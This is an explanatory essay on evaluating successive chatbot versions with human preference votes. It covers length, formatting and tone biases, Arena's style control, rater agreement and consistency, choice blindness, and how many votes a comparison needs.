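An answer's length, layout and tone can influence raters even when the evaluator asks them only about accuracy. When two versions are close in ability, a style change in nearly every answer can affect the overall ratings more than the few prompts on which one version is really better.

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports how users of the company's chat app chose between two unlabelled answers mid-conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%, with ties counted separately. Assuming that appearing on the left or right made no difference, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the rest.

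The same tastes can make a good update look like a regression. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through their API instead of Markdown, the markup that chat apps turn into headings and lists. Scale AI showed their answers unchanged, and both models ranked low. When it adjusted for formatting, o3 rose from ninth to fifth. Short answers also do badly. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that being too short lowered an answer's rating more than a factual error did.

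### Pairs that differ in one feature

Votes on ordinary answers can't show whether people prefer length itself, since a longer answer may also contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore made pairs meant to differ in only one feature. GPT-4o lengthened an answer while changing nothing else, then shortened the long version again. The researchers compared these two rewrites so any oddities of machine rewriting would appear in both. They used the same method for lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

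Several reward models scored the same kinds of pairs. A reward model is a program that learns from human choices and then scores a chatbot's answers during its training.

| Feature added to the answer | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Technical jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Lists and similar structure | about 90% | 89.5% |

The human figures for length and jargon seem to leave out ties, since they match 30 of 89 pairs for length and 19 of 91 for jargon. With so few pairs, the margin of error for length is about 10 points, but people still clearly disliked the padded answers, while the reward models scored them higher. LLM judges also differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they chose the more agreeable answer roughly 75–85% of the time, whereas people split about evenly. Using the model results as evidence about human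 raters would therefore get the direction of the length effect wrong.

The jargon result shows that ordinary votes can mislead, because a feature associated with winning in those votes can lose when it is the only difference between two answers. In 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. In the matched pairs, they chose it only 20.9% of the time. This is probably because jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise, while the rewrites added only the jargon. The rewrites were also aimed at a technical audience, but the raters were general readers, which may explain part of the gap.

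### Confidence and tone

Raters may not notice when a confident tone makes them less careful, though they can see padding. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to write more or less assertively and at different levels of complexity, then asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. A version that makes the same mistakes as its predecessor but sounds more assertive could therefore score better, even when raters are asked to judge only accuracy.

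In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for such patterns in early Arena votes. They compared the two answers in each pair on 29 properties, counting words to measure length and having GPT-4 Turbo label the rest, such as politeness and errors of different severity. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it beat its rival on one property and matched it on the others. An answer with fewer severe errors had a 62.9% chance of winning, compared with 52.5% for fewer moderate errors and 49.0% for fewer minor ones, so voters hardly penalised anything short of a serious mistake. Length was among the three properties voters favoured most in advice, casual conversation and questions of knowledge.

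Admitting limits was among the three least popular properties in all nine groups of prompts that the paper highlights. In 2023 such admissions probably often came with refusals, which users had good reason to dislike. But if a developer updates a model to express more doubt when it is likely to be wrong, voters may rate it lower despite the improvement.

Voters also tend to prefer warm answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. The number of emoji made almost no difference once the analysis accounted for tone, length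 and formatting.

These win rates don't isolate tone, because the cheerful answers may have come from better models. Adjusting for style and tone together raised Claude 3.7 in the ranking and lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta had optimised the experimental version for human preference. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

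### How style control works

Arena's remedy is style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates preference with length and formatting held equal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced it in August 2024. The calculation has four steps.

1. For every vote, count the tokens, headers, lists and bold passages in both answers.
2. Turn each pair of counts a and b into a relative difference, (a − b)/(a + b), and put the four measures on a common scale. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33 before this rescaling, while answers of 520 and 500 differ by only 0.02.
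3. Add these differences, z₁ to z₄, to the Bradley–Terry model, each with its own coefficient γ:

   P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))).

A computer then finds the scores θ and coefficients γ that together make the votes most probable. The evaluator ranks the models by θ alone, which is the same as setting every z to zero. This estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

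In this invented example, length is the only measure and there are no ties. Raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers from an old and a new version.

| Length of the two answers | z | Pairs | New version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 300 words, old 200 | +0.2 | 700 | 406 (58%) |
| Equal | 0 | 200 | 96 (48%) |
| New 200 words, old 300 | −0.2 | 100 | 38 (38%) |

The new version wins 540 comparisons, or 54%. In the fit, its score is about 0.08 below the old version's, and the coefficient for length is about 2. When z is zero, the new version's expected win rate is 1/(1 + exp(0.08)), or 48%. Adjusting for length therefore turns a 28-point lead on Arena's scale into a 14-point deficit. But the margin of error also grows, from about 3 percentage points to about 4, so the adjusted result is compatible with no difference between the versions.

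If the new version had written 50% more on every prompt, every pair would have had the same z, and the fit could not have separated the effect of length on the 58% win rate from the effect of the version itself. This is a risk with successive versions, because an update often changes the length of responses throughout. Arena largely avoids the problem by estimating the coefficients from votes on many models. A developer with only two versions could use Arena's coefficients, but its customers may care more or less about length than Arena's visitors do.

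LMSYS published these coefficients in 2024.

| Measures in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. That is equivalent to a lead of 43 rating points, more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in November 2026. An answer one unit ahead on all three formatting measures would win only about 52% of the time. When the fit leaves out length, the formatting coefficients rise sharply, because long answers tend to contain more lists and headers, and the fit attributes some of length's effect to them. The length coefficient had changed little by April 2025, when LMArena estimated it at 0.238.

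The adjustment moved several models a long way. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The adjustment can also change how an update is judged. The April and May 2024 releases of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 11th and 10th before it, so the update seemed to have achieved almost nothing. Afterwards, the April release ranked 18th and the May release was still 10th. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, but a developer who saw only the unadjusted ranking could have missed an improvement.

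Style control appears to be the default on Arena's text leaderboard. In August 2025 LMArena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there. This implies that other leaderboards were using style control. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that the company has logged every change to its method since July 2025, and the log contains no reversal up to late October 2026. The score of 1,502 that Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 shared in November was therefore probably adjusted for style, and their unadjusted scores may have differed.

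### Is a preference for length a bias?

The main objection to style control is that longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more. Suppose an update teaches a model to show its working on maths questions. Its answers get longer, more of them are right, and readers can check them. Voters prefer them for good reasons, but style control deducts as much for the added length as it would for the same amount of padding. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could both lengthen and improve an answer.

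The evidence on human raters supports the objection. In Arena's votes, length has by far the largest coefficient and formatting hardly matters. In the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, people disliked added length and overwhelmingly liked added structure. The prompts for both of those tests came from Arena, so different topics are unlikely to fully explain the conflicting results. More plausibly, Arena's voters were rewarding the content of the extra words. People may also notice padding more easily when the two answers are otherwise the same.

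Research on automatic judges offers evidence both that longer answers win because they carry more information and that judges favor length itself. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, a benchmark paper on wordy answers (2026), describes earlier work that separated the information in an answer from its other merits and concluded that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. It also describes reward models that scored longer answers higher even when the extra text didn't help. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74% of decided pairs, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. This looks like bias, though 13 words can add another fact to a short summary.

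Yang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they had lawyers compare documents. The output meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order almost every time. The lawyers matched it only 66.9% of the time, so they weren't always picking the longer document, but length could still have influenced them.

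To test this, the researchers reversed the difference in length. They kept each "excellent" output and had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the weaker one to be longer by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the rewrite had to be about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers made 300 judgements, each matched to a pair they had judged before. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

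Yang and colleagues then divided the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that doesn't:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L.

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. With lengths balanced, the excellent output would win 57% of the time. The estimate is rough because there were only twelve lawyers, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

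The calculation assumes that the excellent output gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter, and that nothing else about the comparison changed. The second assumption is doubtful, because a model with three times as much room may add useful analysis. If this improvement alone took 10 points from the excellent outputs, L would be only 8.3 points and length's share would be 41%.

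For these reasons Yang and colleagues refuse to call the 66% a bias. Good legal work often needs more words to cover unusual cases and competing readings. But the size of the length difference hardly mattered in the original comparisons. The lawyers preferred the intended winner 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, where the longer document had at least 962 more words. If extra words had mainly added value, we might expect a clearer rise. This suggests that some lawyers used length as a shortcut, though it doesn't show how many.

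A sensible first step in comparing two versions is to calculate the win rate with and without style control. If the new version wins 56% without it and 55% with it, the choice of whether to control for style makes no practical difference. If the win rate falls from 56% to 49% after the adjustment, the evaluator needs to know what the extra words contain, which can't be determined from the votes.

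### What a matched-length rewrite can settle

An evaluator can test whether length explains the raters' preference by editing the answers. One person shortens the new version's answers to the length of the old version's, keeping every fact, step and warning, and a second person checks that nothing important is missing. The old version's answers also need a light rewrite, so that both sets have been edited. Fresh raters then compare the two sets.

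Suppose the new version won 56% of the original comparisons. If it still wins 56% after the rewrite, its extra length wasn't the reason for its lead. If it drops to 50%, voters were favoring extra words that added no content. With 1,000 votes in each test, a drop that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the checker finds that the answers can't be condensed without losing something, the extra length is at least partly substance, and style control would have deducted some of that substance from the version's rating.

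The evaluator then has to find out whether readers value that substance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges with a method that would also work for people. Some pairs set an answer against a padded copy of itself, and others set a complete answer against a truncated one. A judge that favours length in itself will choose the longer answer in both cases, while one that judges by content will choose it only in the second. Three of the judges favoured padding, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, but they also chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded answer, at −0.12, and chose the complete one 96% of the time. A judge can therefore favour padding and still recognise completeness, and an overall win rate for longer answers would not have separated the two.

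A good editor may improve an answer while condensing it, which would make the new model version look better than it is. Shortening a model's normal answer is still safer than telling the model to be brief, because a length limit can affect the model's work as well as its wording, as Claude Code's word limits did.

Formatting is the easiest feature to equalise. A short program can strip the markup from both answers, or the evaluator can show both with the same kind of headings and lists. Cheerful openings and emoji are also easy to remove. Confidence is much harder to equalise because it is often part of the claim. "This dose is safe" and "this dose is probably safe" give a patient different information, so a rewrite that makes them equally confident changes the content. To judge a change in confidence, the evaluator needs questions with known answers, and should check whether the new version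 sounds surer only when it is right or also when it is wrong.

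## How consistent raters are with each other and with themselves

Even when an evaluator has controlled for order, labels and style, two raters sometimes pick different answers from the same pair, and a rater who judges the pair again a few days later may pick the other answer. An evaluator needs to know how often this happens before concluding much from a win rate of 53%.

### Measuring agreement

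The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators compared answers about health check-ups from a new system and another system, without knowing which system had written which answer. The table below is inferred from the published totals for their 120 pairs.

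| | Second evaluator chose the new system | Second evaluator chose the other system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator chose the new system | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| First evaluator chose the other system | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 38 | 120 |

They agreed on 76 + 34 = 110 pairs, or 91.7%. But both chose the new system about two thirds of the time, so they would often have agreed even if they had voted without reading. The agreement expected by chance is

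(80/120 × 82/120) + (40/120 × 38/120) = 56.1%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.917 − 0.561) / (1 − 0.561) = 0.81.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, and it still works when some votes are missing. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha estimates chance disagreement from everyone's votes pooled together. The pool here has 162 votes for the new system and 78 for the other, so two votes drawn at random would differ 44.1% of the time. The evaluators differed on 8.3% of pairs, so alpha is also 0.81.

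Raw agreement and kappa can both be uninformative when nearly every verdict is the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they know about a user's preferences, two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 items in one check, but their kappa was 0.000. This happens when one annotator gives every item the same label and the other differs on a single item. Chance agreement is then also 99.5%, so kappa is zero. The annotators may have been excellent, but with items like these neither statistic is much evidence of it. The problem is rare when two versions are closely matched. If each wins about half the time and there are no ties, chance agreement is about 50%, and 70% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.40.

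Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Experts whom LMSYS asked to judge 160 pairs of answers from Arena agreed with the site's visitors 72% to 83% of the time, but those pairs compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models. *DMoERM* (2024) puts agreement in several earlier preference datasets at 60% to 75%. It found that annotators agreed more if they first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic. Scoring these first makes the votes more reliable, but it may push raters towards qualities that the product's users care less about.

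### What ties do to the figure

A tie button gives raters another way to disagree. Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs of answers from an old and a new version.

| | B prefers new | B declares a tie | B prefers old |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers new | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| A declares a tie | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| A prefers old | 5 | 8 | 20 |

The two raters give the same verdict on 60 of the 100 pairs, with a kappa of 0.39. If the evaluator leaves out every pair that either rater called a tie, they agree on 50 of the remaining 60, or 83%, and kappa rises to 0.66. Counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement gives 75% across all the pairs. The raters prefer opposite answers on only 10 pairs, so the evaluator could also report that they did not contradict each other on 90% of them. The same effect appears in real data. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people agreed with each other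 about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, had six people judge 120 pairs of answers from six models. They left out one rater who agreed less with the others, and the remaining five had an alpha of 0.47. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. For comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) collected 14 studies in which people classified texts. Alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven.

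The 0.47 somewhat overstates the raters' agreement. Casu and colleagues labelled each vote with the name of the preferred model or as a tie, which made seven possible labels. Their figures imply that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would match only about 17% of the time. But a rater comparing two models can only choose one of them or a tie, and random votes among those three options would match about 35% of the time. With that higher rate of chance agreement, the same votes give an alpha of roughly 0.32. Casu and colleagues also calculated agreement using three options, with half credit when one rater chose a tie and another chose a model. Each rater's chance-corrected agreement with the other four was then between 0.30 and 0.41.

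The two raters in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) differed even more in their use of ties. Both were researchers, and they ranked AI-written research proposals on ten topics for five qualities, including novelty and clarity, which produced 150 comparisons. They gave the same verdict on 44.0% of the comparisons and preferred opposite proposals on only 10.0%. On the other 46.0%, one had a preference and the other gave a tie.

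Much of the gap between 44% exact agreement and 90% non-contradiction came from one researcher's frequent ties. Depending on the quality being judged, that researcher declared ties in 30% to 83% of comparisons, and the other in at most 17%. On clarity, they never contradicted each other but agreed exactly only 20% of the time. Non-contradiction is a lenient measure because someone who always declares a tie can't contradict anybody. In the invented table above, random votes with the same totals would avoid contradiction 72% of the time. The study was also small, so the 95% interval for exact agreement is wide, from 30% to 58%.

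In a version comparison, contradictory votes are a more serious disagreement than a tie from one rater and a preference from the other. Ties are left out of the win rate, but when two raters pick opposite versions, at least one has moved the win rate in a direction the other would dispute. But raters who often declare ties have less influence on the result, so an evaluator should check whether they are a particular kind of user.

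### How often people repeat their own verdicts

Different tastes may explain why two people disagree, but taste is a less likely explanation when one person gives two different verdicts on the same pair.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested how consistent raters are with themselves as part of a study of chatbots that remember personal details. Participants saw two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with their personal memories and one without, and said which they would rather receive. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden.

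| First verdict | Preferred the same answer three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Ten people and 75 judgements are a very small sample. Even if every judgement were independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate would run from about 57% to 77%, and judgements from the same person probably aren't independent. The difference between strong and slight preferences is plausible, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six. The rate for slight preferences is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance.

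The 68% could understate how consistent the participants were. None of the 75 first verdicts was a tie, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, and the study would not have counted that as agreement. Some of the 24 mismatches may therefore be faded preferences rather than reversals. The 68% could also overstate how consistent people would be when comparing versions, because the researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a substantial difference to the answer. Two successive versions may differ less, and people may then change their minds more often.

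The researchers therefore tested their prediction model only on the "much better" judgements. A developer comparing close versions can't easily do the same, because most of its raters' preferences may be slight.

People can be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate pairs of answers for three kinds of similarity on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again with the sides reversed. For each kind of similarity, 16 to 19 of the 24 repeated ratings were identical to the first, and none differed by more than one point. Two annotators came within one point of each other only 78% to 84% of the time. This suggests that the annotators had fairly stable standards that differed from person to person. But a repeat could come after as few as twelve other items,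 so some annotators may have remembered their first rating.

A rater can be consistent and still apply an unusual standard. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) had one Italian and one German annotator rate narration that describes video for blind people. Their kappas with their own earlier ratings were 0.72 and 0.80. The Italian annotator never gave the top mark, even to descriptions written by people. Repeating the ratings can't reveal this strictness, because the annotator is just as strict each time. It would distort a test in which a more lenient annotator rated the other version, but in a pairwise comparison the same person judges both.

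Evaluators can also use repeated pairs to check their raters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues mathematically that this often works better than comparing raters with an expert, especially when the two answers are close. A careful rater may disagree with the expert about a close pair but should still repeat their own choice. The 58.6% for slight preferences casts some doubt on that assumption, though it comes from only 29 judgements. Repeated pairs won't catch a careless rater who always picks the longer answer.

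### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) tested whether people notice when the answer they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of short chatbot answers and picked the better one in each pair. After each of ten of these choices, a new page showed the chosen answer alone, with no A or B label, and asked for a reason. On four of the ten pages, the heading "You selected this response as the better one" appeared above the answer the participant had just rejected.

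Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps.

The experiment measured whether people noticed the wrong answer and said so. It does not show that 91% of the votes were meaningless, because the swap came after the vote and every recorded vote was the participant's own choice. Testing whether preferences were stable would have required participants to choose between the same two answers again, and none did. Someone can prefer one of two unfamiliar paragraphs for a good reason and still not recognise, a second later, that the paragraph on the screen is the other one.

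The written reasons suggest that many participants did have a preference.

| What the participant wrote | Swapped trials |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 |
| Gave a reason that fitted the substituted answer | 42 |
| Wrote something too vague to match with either | 71 |

In 69 cases, people explained their original choice while a different answer was on the screen. Only an explicit objection counted as detection, so the count may also have missed some participants who noticed a swap and wrote a reason anyway. If replies to a final questionnaire are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

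Wu argues more broadly that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so the way an evaluator asks can shape the result. That may be true, but choice blindness is only indirect evidence for it. The experiment casts more doubt on written reasons than on votes, since 42 of the explanations defended an answer the writer had rejected. An evaluator who wants reasons should keep both answers on the screen while raters explain their choices.

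### How random errors shrink a win rate

Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair but votes for the other answer with probability e, because of a misreading, a slip or a passing mood. If raters really prefer the new version on a share p of the pairs, it keeps 1 − e of those votes and picks up e of the others by mistake:

observed win rate = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

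Like careless votes, these errors pull the result towards 50%. Repeated votes provide an estimate of e, because two votes on the same pair match when both are right or both are wrong:

repeat agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

A repeat agreement of 68% gives e = 0.2. The measured lead over 50% is then 60% of its true size, so a true win rate of 55% appears as 53%.

| Repeat agreement | e | True 55% appears as | True 60% appears as |
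|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% (slight preferences) | 0.29 | 52.1% | 54.1% |
| 68.0% (all) | 0.20 | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| 73.9% (strong preferences) | 0.15 | 53.5% | 56.9% |
| 90.0% (invented, for comparison) | 0.05 | 54.5% | 58.9% |

These figures are rough. Sampling error in the 68% alone means a true 55% could appear as anything from about 51.9% to 53.7%. The formula also ignores ties. If ten of the 24 mismatches in the October study were ties on the second vote, people repeated 51 of their 65 remaining choices, which lowers the error rate e to about 0.12. But if participants remembered some of their first votes and repeated them to be consistent, the true error rate is higher than 0.2.

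The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. If they aren't, noise can reverse a lead as well as shrink it. Suppose raters prefer the new version on 60% of pairs, but always slightly, and prefer the old version on the other 40%, always strongly. With the error rates in the table, the new version keeps 71% of its own votes and gains 15% of the old version's, so it loses with a win rate of about 48.6% when it should have won with 60%. Real preferences won't divide so neatly, but a version that makes many small improvements and a few bad mistakes could lose in this way.

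*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) deals with the same problem in LLM judges by estimating a separate rate for each direction of error. Its test on Arena data used 10% of the human votes to estimate these rates, then corrected the judge's verdicts on the rest. The method treats each human vote as the truth, though the same person might have voted differently on another day.

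Some people may have no settled preference between two similar answers and may only lean one way, choosing the new version seven times in ten. Their three votes for the old version aren't mistakes. The 53% is then a fair estimate of how often people will choose the new version on any one occasion, and the "true" 55% is the share of comparisons in which they would choose it more often than not. An evaluator should report the observed win rate and give any corrected figure separately, with its assumptions.

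### Why totals can be steady when single votes are not

Unreliable votes can still add up to a reliable total, as the lawyers' pooled judgements did. Suppose raters cast 1,000 votes, really prefer the new version on 550 pairs, and make errors 20% of the time. On average, the new version loses 110 votes by mistake and gains 90, for a total of 530. The errors cut its lead from 100 votes to 60, which makes the lead harder to detect. If the same people judge the same pairs again a week later, about 320 votes will change, but most of the changes will cancel out. About two times in three, the new total will be within 18 votes of the old one.

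Wu found a similar pattern when training reward models on human choices. Randomly reversing 30% of the choices reduced a small model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points, but reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for the better and worse answers.

Split-half reliability measures how stable an overall result is by comparing the results from two random halves of the data. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it in a study of where chatbots should put advertisements. Twelve annotators compared answers that differed mainly in whether the advertisement came before the answer, at one of two places inside it, or after it. The researchers split the 258 conversations into halves 100 times and calculated a preference score for each position in each half.

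They then measured the correlation ρ between the two sets of scores. Each half has only half the data, so they used the standard Spearman–Brown correction to estimate the reliability of the full set:

reliability = 2ρ / (1 + ρ).

For overall preference, the result was 0.975 when the advertisements were labelled "sponsored" and 0.966 when they weren't. The totals imply only one judgement per question for each comparison, so the annotators produced a steady ranking without anyone rating the same pair twice.

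The correlation of 0.97 doesn't transfer directly to two versions of a chatbot, because it describes four positions, some of which differed greatly in popularity. Without the label, the score was 0.132 for an advertisement at the front and 0.352 for one late in the answer, and differences that large are easy to reproduce. With two close versions there is only one difference to estimate, and the evaluator should compare the win rates in the two halves directly. If the new version wins 54% in one half and 49% in the other, a high correlation from another study doesn't make the result reliable.

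Ai and colleagues also split the data by conversation, not by annotator, so the same twelve people, all university students or researchers, could contribute to both halves. If they shared an unusual dislike of advertisements at the front, it would appear in both halves and raise the measured reliability. Splitting by annotator would be a stricter test, and splitting by type of user would be stricter still.

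Averaging removes random errors because some favour the new version and others the old one, but a shared bias pushes every vote in the same direction. Two equally good versions might split the votes 56% to 44% because raters generally like the more confident wording of one of them. Collecting 10,000 votes instead of 100 would cut the margin of error from about 10 percentage points to about 1, but the result would still be centred on 56%.

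An LLM judge's consistent bias can be much larger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, users chose the answer written with personal memories in 45.0% of the pairs on which they had a strong preference. GPT-5.2 chose it in 67.2% of the same pairs, even after the researchers combined its verdicts from seeing the answers in both orders.

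## How many votes are needed and how to compute the result

More votes can't remove a bias that every rater shares, but they do reduce random error, and an evaluator can work out in advance roughly how many a comparison needs. If the votes are independent of one another, the standard error of a win rate p based on n non-tied votes is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true win rate, which is the rate that unlimited similar votes would give. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured win rate to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true win rate.

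Suppose the new version wins 530 of 1,000 votes. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.9% to 56.1%. Because the interval includes 50%, the lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Halving the interval's width would take 4,000 votes.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this kind of formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula fails most obviously when one side wins nearly every vote. For 19 wins out of 20, it gives an interval from 85% to an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 76% to 99%. When two versions are close, the formula is fairly accurate even with 100 votes, because the win rate is near 50%.

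### Votes needed to detect a difference

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. If the true win rate is 53%, a test with 1,000 votes has a power of just under 50%, so the evaluator might as well toss a coin. Evaluators usually aim for 80%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an approximation for the number of non-tied votes, where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is

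n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4δ²).

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 260 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 53% | 2,200 | 2,900 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Because δ is squared, halving the difference quadruples the votes needed. Errors by inconsistent raters can shrink a true 55% to a measured 53%, which multiplies the votes needed by about 2.8. If raters declare a tie in 40% of comparisons, getting 2,200 usable votes takes about 3,700 comparisons. Detecting the 2-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard would take about 237,000 direct votes, even with no ties.

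Most comparisons between unrelated models need far fewer votes. Lee looked at 34 pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied Arena votes each. In the median pair, the stronger model won 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough for 90% power. Only six pairs had win rates between 40% and 60%, but successive versions of one product are more likely to be that close.

Lee suggests collecting 30 to 100 votes first and using the result to estimate how many more are needed. In Lee's example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes, which implies a full test of about 730 votes at 90% power. But the confidence interval runs from 42% to 70%, so the true win rate could easily be 52%, which would take 6,600 votes to detect. A small pilot can reveal a large difference but can't measure a small one precisely. It is safer to decide what size of difference would matter and plan enough votes to detect it.

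A test with too few votes can also mislead when its result is significant. With 200 votes, a win rate has to reach about 57% to be significant. If the new version's true win rate is 52%, fewer than one test in ten will give a significant result. About one in 15 of those results will favour the wrong version, and the rest will show a lead at least three times as large as the real one.

### When votes are not independent

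Twenty votes from someone who dislikes bullet points partly repeat the same information, and so do twenty votes on the same prompt. Statisticians call such groups clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula from survey research for the damage they do:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of votes in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between two votes from the same cluster. ρ is 0 if the votes are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative.

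Suppose 50 raters each judge 20 prompts, and the correlation ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 513 independent votes, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 4.3. With 200 raters judging five prompts each, the 1,000 votes would be equivalent to about 833. When the average win rate is near 50%, a correlation of 0.05 means that individual raters' win rates typically differ from the average by about 11 points.

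Each additional vote from the same raters adds less information. With ρ at 0.05, 50 raters can never provide more information than 1,000 independent votes, no matter how many prompts each judges. That isn't enough to detect a true win rate of 53% with 80% power, so the evaluator would need more raters.

Clustering can greatly increase the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions.

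Evaluators can also avoid estimating ρ by resampling their data, a method known as the bootstrap. To resample by rater, the evaluator draws raters at random, returning each one to the pool before the next draw, until there are as many draws as raters. Some raters are drawn more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the win rate, counting all of a rater's votes each time that rater was drawn. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates forms the interval. Resampling by prompt works the same way, except that the evaluator draws prompts and counts all the votes on each one.

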